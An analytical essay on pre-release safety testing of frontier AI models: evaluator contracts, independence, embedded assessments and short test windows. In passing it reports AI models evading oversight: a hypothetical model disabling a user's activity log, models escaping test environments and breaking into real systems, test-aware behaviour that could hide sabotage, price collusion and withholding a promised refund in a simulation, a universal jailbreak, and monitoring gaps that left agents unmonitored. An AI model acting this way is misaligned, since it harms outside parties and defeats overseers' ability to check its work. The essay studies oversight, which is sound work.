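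General availability is the worst trigger for the report, because the developer alone decides when it happens, and Google could have waited until June. A trigger based on payment would cover the twenty firms but miss a free chatbot with 100 million users. EU product law avoids this gap by counting free supply. A threshold based on the number of users would track exposure. If 100 million people use a model for 30 days before the report appears, the twenty firms would need more than 800 years to match that exposure. But outsiders can't easily count users, whereas anyone can check whether a model is open to the public by trying to sign up.

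Public access therefore seems the best trigger for a public report, with a user threshold to catch developers that invite millions of people one at a time. Neither rule would cover the twenty firms, but a public report on a product that only they can buy would help few other people. The firms need the test results before they connect the model to anything important, and the developer could share these under a confidentiality agreement.

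Developers should have to test a model before anyone outside has it, earlier than they have to publish, because a small first release stage does little to limit harm from malicious users. The Seoul commitments already go further and include risk assessment before and during training "as appropriate". In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) considers what developers should disclose before training begins, and which of it should go only to trusted bodies such as governments.

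Under SB 53, which California has since enacted, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than it deploys the model, and the largest developers must state in it how far outside evaluators were involved. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, which would cover both the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the twenty firms' access. The law exempts access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer whose preview terms allow only evaluation and testing, as Google Cloud's do for most previews, could try to use this exemption, but its case would be weak if the twenty firms were paying to use the model in their daily work.

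### Google's practice since then

Google no longer waits for general availability before it publishes a model card. Google DeepMind's list shows that the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro was last updated on 19 February 2026, and Google Cloud's terms that year still classed the model as a preview. The same terms classed Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, and its card was last updated on 18 November 2025. The list gives only the latest update for each card, so it doesn't show how soon after release each card first appeared.

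Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) describes the company's longer technical report as covering the generally available Gemini 2.5 models. A customer who wanted more detail about a preview might therefore still have to wait for that report.

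## What outside evaluators sign: the contract terms OpenAI published

If a developer publishes its safety results late or leaves some out, the outside evaluators who tested the model could publish their own, but whether they may depends on their contracts, which the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers negotiate these contracts individually and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

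On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts fill three paragraphs, and OpenAI calls them "illustrative", so some evaluators may have signed different terms. Small differences in their wording determine what an evaluator may publish.

### The wording

The excerpts seem to come from at least two contracts. Two of the paragraphs call the evaluator the "Supplier". The third, which is more generous, refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party".

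Under the Supplier terms, an evaluator may use its work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI must also approve the text in writing before the evaluator publishes it or shows it to anyone else. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own work product, so the results of a test that the evaluator designed and ran itself can be confidential. It also includes any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, along with its outputs and anything the evaluator discovered by using it.

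The Researcher terms have more exceptions. The duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. A non-commercial publication needs no approval if its results come from a version OpenAI has made generally available. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

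OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the approval clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so on the published wording it could refuse to approve a report because it is embarrassing. The excerpts also set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, and close to a launch a slow answer may have the same effect as a refusal.

The contract terms are themselves confidential, so an evaluator normally cannot show them to a journalist or a customer. Information stops being confidential, however, if it becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. Evaluators can therefore now discuss the excerpts OpenAI published, though perhaps not whether their own contracts contain the same wording.

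### A fault found a week before launch

Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased OpenAI model that can carry out long tasks on a user's computer. A week before launch, the evaluator discovers that the model sometimes switches off the activity log the user relies on to check its work. The evaluator tells OpenAI the same day and drafts a report. What the evaluator may publish depends on what OpenAI does next and on which form of contract the evaluator signed.

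| What OpenAI does | Under the Supplier terms | Under the Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the exact version tested | Written approval needed | Non-commercial publication apparently needs no approval |
| Releases a later version | Written approval needed | Approval needed, unless the evaluator finds the fault again in the public version |
| Releases the model, but the fault appeared only with safeguards off | Written approval needed | Approval needed, because the version without safeguards is still not public |
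| Cancels the release | Written approval needed, with no end date in the excerpts | Approval needed for two years, or longer if the finding is a trade secret |

Under the Supplier terms, the launch makes little difference. The released model is no longer secret, but the evaluator's work product is still confidential and still needs approval. Repeating the test on the public model as an ordinary customer is also risky, because the terms let the evaluator use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI, and its knowledge of where to look came from those services.

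The Researcher terms protect publication best when OpenAI releases the model unchanged. If OpenAI retrains the model in the final week before release, the version the evaluator tested never becomes public. This may be harmless if the retraining fixed the fault the evaluator found. If the retraining only made the fault rarer, the evaluator has to find it again in the released model, without its earlier special access.

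An evaluator has the least freedom to publish when a fault is serious enough that OpenAI cancels the launch. Cancellation protects customers, but another developer may be training a model with the same fault, and OpenAI's own staff may keep using the cancelled one. After two years, an evaluator under the Researcher terms could publish, unless OpenAI argued that the finding revealed a trade secret about how it trains its models.

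The evaluator may talk to OpenAI, but the Supplier terms forbid it to disclose confidential information "to others". That includes customers about to install the model, rival evaluators who could check the result, and officials who ask informally. The published Supplier paragraphs have no exception for court orders, though the full contract may have one, and a private contract can't override a court anyway. None of the excerpts lets an evaluator report an urgent danger to a public authority or to OpenAI's board on its own initiative. American trade-secret law protects individuals who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but releasing a model with a known fault may not violate any law.

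OpenAI often summarises outside tests in its system cards, and the excerpts don't settle how freely an evaluator can dispute those summaries. Suppose the card for this model mentions "minor logging irregularities", and the evaluator thinks they were not minor. The evaluator can repeat OpenAI's description, which is now public, but seems to need OpenAI's permission to explain what is wrong with it. It is also unclear whether the evaluator may say publicly that OpenAI refused permission.

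### Why an evaluator might soften a report

Evaluators' independence is a concern even if no one is corrupt. In most places, a developer can choose which outsiders, if any, test an unreleased model. An organisation that specialises in such tests needs access to do its work, attract staff and be taken seriously. It will also want access to the next model, and the developer will decide whether to grant it after reading the organisation's report on this one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this relationship as a lopsided power dynamic with potential conflicts of interest.

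OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results, but the next contract still can, even if no one writes that down. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 per model and hopes to test ten more. If a blunt report raises the chance of losing OpenAI as a client by ten percentage points, it costs the evaluator $200,000 on average, as much as the fee for the current work.

Evaluators that decline payment still depend on developers for access. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, began with informal pilots in which companies gave it non-public access and free computing credits. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, it argued that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments. A formal commitment covering several models would help more than a larger fee, since a developer could not withdraw it after one unwelcome report.

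An evaluator can soften a report without writing anything false. It may leave out a result seen only twice, or accept that a worrying test was outside the agreed scope. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add that close relationships with a developer's staff can influence an evaluator in the same way as money. They also point out that developers may commission reviews mainly when they expect good results, which would make the published record look too favourable even if every evaluator were frank.

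Control over publication also affects how much a developer tests. As the earlier calculation showed, publishing a report of a fault can raise the developer's share of the loss, which makes more testing worthwhile. A developer that can refuse publication learns about the fault but avoids most of that increase, while still publishing reports in which evaluators found no faults.

### What the developers' side can say

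Some control over publication is reasonable. A report that explained how to get a model to help with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers, especially before the developer had fixed the problem. Evaluators also see information that rivals would pay for. If they could publish whatever they liked, OpenAI would probably show them much less of it, which could make their tests shallower.

Reviewing a report for accuracy is also useful. In the invented example, the evaluator's own software might have switched off the log, and OpenAI's engineers could be the first to notice. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured chance to correct factual errors. The dispute is mostly about whether a developer should be able to do more than correct errors and remove sensitive details.

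Security is a weaker reason for refusing access altogether. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not stop safety-critical evaluations. It proposes shared definitions of the different levels of access instead. The paper drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, so the recommendation can't easily be dismissed as hostile to the developers.

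Evaluators have published criticism, which is the best reply to the worry about their independence. OpenAI lists reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after its review. Evaluators have also worked under freer terms than those in the excerpts. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. In the same period, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and published an account of the work.

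These reports show that developers do not block everything unfavourable, but not how much developers block or evaluators leave out. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious faults in three, but two of those reports never appear. Readers see eight reports, one of which describes a serious fault, and conclude that 12.5% of the models have serious faults rather than 30%. In its post, OpenAI names reports that it approved but does not say how many it has refused or shortened.

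The evidence for softened reports is also thin, and rests mainly on the incentives. It would be much easier to find out if every evaluator could announce, before anyone knew the result, that it was testing a model, because outsiders could then count the reports that never came out. A developer that allowed this would reveal almost nothing, except perhaps that a new model was coming.

### Standards, shared money and compulsory audits

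The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to settle some of these terms in advance so that each evaluator does not have to bargain alone. Its general standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. In 2026 the Forum added minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, these evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

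Full editorial control is hard to reconcile with the Supplier terms, which let OpenAI withhold approval of the whole text. An evaluator that insisted on the Forum's condition would have to negotiate a different contract or decline the work. A small organisation acting alone has little power to negotiate, because the developer can hire another evaluator. If most competent evaluators refuse the same clause, the developer must either change it or release a model without well-known testers, which customers and journalists would notice.

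OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators' reports increasingly need to describe the system tested, its tools, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. This list comes from *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026. These details would let a reader judge whether an evaluator had tried hard enough, but an evaluator bound by the Supplier terms still needs approval to publish them.

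Evaluators' funding could come from somewhere other than the developer under test. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. An evaluator could then criticise one company with less fear of losing its income. The companies would still supply all the money, though, and the plan helps less with access, because a fund can't make a developer provide its model for testing.

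Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party to carry out an independent audit every year, so they can't avoid one by declining to invite anyone. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's work has some of the same reasons to be lenient.

The audit also checks only whether the developer complies with the section of the act that requires it to publish a safety framework, including its approach to using outside assessors. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. A developer that has promised outside tests will need records to show the auditor that it arranged them, which gives evaluators' findings a new use. But an annual audit may not coincide with a launch, so it can't replace tests of a particular model before release.

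### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators a lasting place inside the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. It addresses a limitation of the usual tests, in which evaluators receive a finished model through an interface and can't see how the developer trains it, monitors it or uses it internally.

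Two short trials came before the promises. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR found weaknesses that it thought would have been "highly non-obvious" to somebody without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One of them had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

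The second trial followed an accident during an internal test, in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, investigated on site for six days instead of the planned two. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

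Both companies have since begun larger projects. By mid-October, Anthropic had given a six-person METR team employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the team to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also have a right of access that the bank cannot withdraw.

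On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers, that models have tried to do so during tests or internal use, and that monitors would miss the reasoning behind such behaviour. Goodfire will study models' internal workings and help monitor training.

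In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The wording supports that criticism. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which for Apollo's first stage means selected models, checkpoints and training data. An employee who becomes suspicious can usually check related systems, whereas Apollo may have to ask for access. This is a pilot, however, and OpenAI may widen access later.

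On publication, the new terms are much better for evaluators than the 2025 excerpts.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do to a report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Supplier terms, published November 2025 | Withhold approval, with no grounds listed |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | No right of approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
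| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Redact narrowly defined sensitive information, with the evaluator keeping editorial control |

If Apollo found the fault in the activity log, OpenAI could ask it to remove the confidential evidence, but not to drop the conclusion just because it looked bad. Apollo could explain how the missing evidence affected its argument. A more restrictive condition bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. The condition protects against gossip and misunderstandings, but concerns that employees mention informally are often the hardest to establish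 from documents.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, evaluators would report serious problems to a named senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company fails to act. They also suggest that evaluators rotate between reviews and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, since someone who shares an office with a company's staff for a year may start to think like them.

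Embedded evaluators are unlikely to replace the developer's own tests before a launch, at least for now. They mainly study training, monitoring and internal use, and Charnock and colleagues leave the final tests of a finished model to evaluators who use an ordinary interface. Embedded evaluators also need help from the developer's engineers, so they provide less free labour than outsiders who run a standard test. They are useful because they find weaknesses that the staff have overlooked, and this work doesn't replace the tests the developer already knows how to run.

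### Who is responsible when a test does damage

An evaluation can harm people who aren't involved in it. In cyber tests, evaluators often turn off a model's safeguards and let it attack a simulated network. In July 2026, several such tests reached real systems. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases involving outside evaluators.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet so that models could fetch tools, as a human attacker would. It named the networks the models were allowed to attack, but did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. The Institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services, and the rest involved another company's models. In one of those two, the model made a server holding attack code reachable from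 the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real outside system had contacted the server. The Institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Irregular's test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and Irregular had told the models that it was, but a configuration mistake left it connected. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected parties were told. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account. Models from other developers had caused related incidents in the same environment.

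OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of test configurations, controls and increasingly capable models. For the first incident, the Institute said its own unclear instructions may have been a cause. For the second incident, OpenAI pointed to Irregular's misconfiguration and noted that the model had not needed a sophisticated escape. OpenAI did not discuss who would compensate the website's owner, and its published contract excerpts contain no indemnity or insurance clause that would settle this.

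The website's owner had signed nothing, so no agreement between OpenAI and Irregular could take away the owner's right to sue either company. Nor could either company give a model permission to enter someone else's system. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contractual "safe harbour", a promise by the developer not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and within the agreed scope. That would protect an evaluator from legal action by the developer, but not by the owner of a website the model had attacked.

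Suppose a similar accident shuts down an online shop and costs it $4 million, and a court holds the evaluator and the developer each responsible for the whole loss. The evaluator has $1 million in assets and insurance. If the evaluator has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays $1 million and the developer pays the remaining $3 million. If the developer has agreed to indemnify the evaluator, the developer pays everything. An evaluator that faced bankruptcy after one mistake might refuse realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, or demand a much higher fee. But an evaluator that bore none of the loss would have less reason to check its network settings.

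The developer also needs an incentive to be careful, because it knows most about what the model can do and decides whether to supply a version without safeguards. Before supplying one, it could require proof that the test network is isolated. A contract that made the evaluator liable for the whole loss would weaken that incentive, unless the evaluator was too small to pay.

The changes announced in August concerned testing practice, not compensation. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. Irregular added safeguards to its environment and began writing a paper on how to contain such tests.

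OpenAI also promised clearer rules for reporting incidents, apparently in response to a delay. The Institute detected the activity on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. During that time, OpenAI could not warn other evaluators who were giving the same model similar freedom.

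## How long outside evaluators get before release

Even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish can report only what it had time to find. Its test window, the time it has with a model before release, is often short. Among the evaluators that developers have named, disclosed windows range from three working days to about three weeks of work.

### The disclosed windows

Developers sometimes give the dates in their system cards, and evaluators sometimes do so in their reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects quotations from both. miclchen drafted the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so its exact dates deserve some caution. The details about Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

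| Model and release | Evaluator | Test window | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Tested autonomous abilities and AI research skills |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Had an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI gives the lower figure, METR the higher |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Tested for automated AI research, escape from human control and sabotage |
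| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Had an early checkpoint; tested for misalignment |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Gave preliminary findings after ten days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Began 11 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Found no sabotage of safety research |
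| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Found new software vulnerabilities |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Had two checkpoints; found above-expert help with virology lab work |

Access periods before release have followed no steady trend. METR had six days with o1-preview, three weeks with GPT-5 less than a year later, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and, ten weeks later, three working days with its successor.

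The figures also measure different things. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release but spent three weeks on the evaluation, which left out alignment and misuse. In early 2024, Google gave outside testers access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", according to miclchen, but some of them worked on it only one to three days a week. A group that worked one day a week for four weeks would put in four days, one more than the UK institute's three.

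Evaluators who get long access may still not test the final model. Outside red-teamers had access to successive checkpoints of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI compressed its safety evaluation into one week. The two accounts are compatible because the red-teamers spent most of those ten weeks on earlier versions.

The companies that reported the longest windows gave the least detail about them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before deployment. OpenAI answered two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok-4. xAI and OpenAI also reported giving evaluators a version trained without refusals, while Google only switched off the filters. But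 xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them how they used the time. Google's deepest access was to the preview of 6 May 2025. The public had been using an earlier version since March, so some of what Google counts as testing before deployment may have happened after the model's first release.

All these figures have a selection problem, because many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. The figures could be too high, because developers are more likely to publish a testing period that reflects well on them, or too low, because evaluators are more likely to mention one that was too short to do the work. Days can also be the wrong measure for a ready-made set of attacks that software can run. For Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the numbers of attacks and attempts that OpenAI reported are more informative than a start and end date.

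### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The UK institute had three working days with an early checkpoint, and used them to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally. It found no sabotage in its scenarios. The model also refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5.

The institute's results on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, were less reassuring. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. The institute warned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. The institute later confirmed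 that its findings seemed to hold for the released version.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, had a week for its cyber tests. The center gave the model hundreds of challenges and had it help human specialists with real tasks, and in the process found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software. The center also spent a week on biology, but Anthropic's account of that work gives no results.

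Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second two days later. In preliminary tests, it found no flagrant misalignment. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested, and a model that thinks so may behave well for that reason. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and stated in a summary it wrote with Anthropic that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. The first checkpoint arrived 12 days before the launch, but according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing.

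Apollo's refusal to give an assessment was more informative than a report that it had found no flagrant misalignment. Such a report would have been true, but many readers would have taken it as a pass. Anthropic launched the model without the assessment, so the testing window limited what anyone outside the company knew about the model's alignment on the day of release. There is no mention of a request for more time in the summary, so the refusal doesn't prove that Anthropic turned one down. Another month might not have been enough anyway, because nobody has a dependable way to test a model that recognises tests.

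Anthropic's own staff were short of time too. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own evaluation, but did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of dangerous goals. It also skipped three of the 40 challenges in a public cyber benchmark because of infrastructure and timing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argued that the model's capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing. Anthropic called the safety evaluation its most comprehensive so far, which is compatible with thezvi's argument if each model needs more testing than the last.

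### What more time buys

An evaluator needs time to learn how to get the best performance from a model. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a speed-up of at most 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. An evaluator with time only for the standard scaffold would therefore have concluded that the model could do slightly under 8 hours of human work, when it could do more than 40.

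Evaluators also need time to write new tests. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tools and public benchmarks. That may be enough for a model much like the last one. But Apollo's existing tests had stopped working on Opus 4.6, so it had no useful tests to run in the short time available.

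Evaluators need time to check strange results. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, reported that Opus 4.6 agreed prices with its competitors and considered not paying a refund it had promised. Under its instructions, the model's bank balance was the only measure of its success, and Anthropic was unsure how far this wording had caused the behaviour. Repeating the simulation with milder instructions would help to answer that. It could also show that criticism of the model was mistaken, so a longer testing period can benefit the developer as well as the public.

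Rare failures show up only in repeated runs, and developers often limit how many requests an evaluator may send. Suppose the limit allows 1,000 runs a day and a failure occurs once in 5,000 runs. An evaluator with three days has about a 55% chance of missing it. With 20 days, the chance falls to about 2%.

Unequal time also makes models harder to compare. Anthropic asked biologists to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help, and counted the critical errors in their work. Those who used Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6 errors, while those who used Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. The higher count suggests that Opus 4.6 was less helpful, but Anthropic accepts that the shorter time may explain some of the difference.

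### How often a short test misses a fault

If an evaluator takes 15 working days on average to find a certain fault, and is equally likely to find it on each day it is still looking, the chance of missing the fault in t working days is e^(−t/15). The last column of the table assumes the model had a 20% chance of containing the fault before anyone tested it.

| Working days of testing | Chance of missing the fault | Chance that the fault is there after a clean test |
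|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 17% |
| 8 | 59% | 13% |
| 20 | 26% | 6% |
| 45 | 5% | 1% |

A three-day test that finds no fault should barely change anyone's mind, since it lowers the estimated chance of a fault only from 20% to 17%. A 20-day test that finds none lowers it to 6%, though 20 days of testing would still miss about one such fault in four.

Set-up time matters more when the window is short. If the evaluator spends the first two days connecting its software and learning how the model behaves, a three-day window leaves one day to search for the fault, and the chance of missing it rises to 94%. In a 20-day window, the same two days of set-up raise that chance only from 26% to 30%.

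Several evaluators working at once could search more than one could in the same period, but time lost to set-up would reduce the gain. Seven teams with three days each would have 21 days in total and miss the fault about 25% of the time, provided they didn't repeat each other's work. If each team spent two days on set-up, only seven days of searching would remain, and they would miss it 63% of the time.

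A short test that finds a problem is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours of expert red-teaming. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test that version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

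The access window has to leave time for the developer to fix problems and for evaluators to test the model again. The second test may need longer than the first, because six hours is enough to find a jailbreak but not to show that no others remain.

### The 20-day standards

Two documents from 2025 give 20 business days as a suitable window: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act, and AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Their wording, as miclchen quotes it, differs in important ways.

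| | EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.4 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "at least 20 business days" | "At least 20 business days" |
| Strength | "appropriate" | "often necessary" |
| Scope | "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods" | "substantially novel systems" |

Neither sentence sets a minimum for every test. The Code's "most" allows for a quick automated test that needs only two days. AEF-1's sentence doesn't cover a small update to a familiar model, and "often" allows for exceptions even among novel models. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe the Code as requiring 20 days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the Code's actual wording.

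According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code also lets signatories go without outside evaluators if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that offered evaluators three days and then reported that none would accept would find it hard to argue that its efforts were reasonable.

METR's access to GPT-5 began on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August. That meets the 20-business-day standard if the access lasted until release, which is unclear. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the standard, and SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5, or at most 40%.

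A developer that gives less time faces no automatic penalty. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer can try to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act, but a short window would not prove a breach on its own. A developer that has signed would have to explain why less time was enough, which should be easy for a minor update and hard for its most capable model yet. AEF-1 has no legal force, but an evaluator that follows it can ask for more time, publish the length of its window with its results, or decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did.

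### Why developers give less

Developers have several reasons for keeping these windows short. They often finish the release version only shortly before launch, so a 20-day test may examine a model that the public never gets. Waiting for a 20-day test instead of a three-day one would also cost a developer $17 million, at the invented rate of $5 million a week used earlier, and a rival may launch in the meantime. Longer access gives outsiders more time to leak or steal secrets. The developer's engineers also have to keep an unfinished model running for the evaluators while they prepare its launch.

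The last two reasons justify some precautions, but not a window of three days. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything evaluators open. How much a leak would reveal depends more on how deep the access is than on how long it lasts. To save staff time, a company can appoint one person to deal with evaluators and adopt standard terms instead of negotiating each test from scratch. Both measures take much less effort after the first model.

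Late checkpoints and competition are harder to answer, because both are reasons not to delay the release. The best reply is to start testing earlier. Suppose an evaluator has 17 days with an earlier checkpoint and three with the final one, and there is an 80% chance that the fault in the calculation above was already in the earlier checkpoint. If it was, the evaluator has 20 days to find it and misses it 26% of the time. If the fault appeared only in the final checkpoint, the evaluator has three days and misses it 82% of the time. Starting earlier therefore lowers the overall chance of missing the fault from 82% to about 37%, without delaying the release.

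An early start also gives the developer more time to fix the problems an evaluator finds, though later training would have removed some of them anyway.

Anthropic ran the biology trials and expert red-teaming of Opus 4.6 on an earlier checkpoint because they took longer, then used quick automated tests to check that the released model had similar abilities. This check is necessary because checkpoints of the same model can differ. Anthropic found that some did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomous work, so it used the highest score from any of them in its assessment. Outside evaluators could do the same if they had several checkpoints and enough time to run the short tests on each.

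Standing access, such as METR and Apollo now have inside Anthropic and OpenAI, would also let evaluators learn the developer's systems and adapt their software before a model is ready. But this mostly saves set-up time. In the earlier example, it would cut the chance of missing the fault in a three-day test from 94% to 82%. Standing access helps much more when evaluators also get early checkpoints.

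Testing can also continue after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want evaluators to combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and to look again after a new release or a serious incident. Some of this already happens. Anthropic published a separate report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk five days after the launch, and METR (2026) reviewed it that month. The review covered Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. This is close to the question that Apollo had lacked time to study.

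Testing after release is reasonable only for faults that a developer can repair before they do much harm. The developer also has more to lose by acting on a bad result after release, because it may have to withdraw a product from paying customers rather than delay a launch.

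## Unpaid and uninvited testers: the Sora protest and legal protection for researchers

Formal evaluators at least have a contract and an agreed period of access. Other people test AI models as unpaid volunteers or without asking the developer.

### The Sora protest

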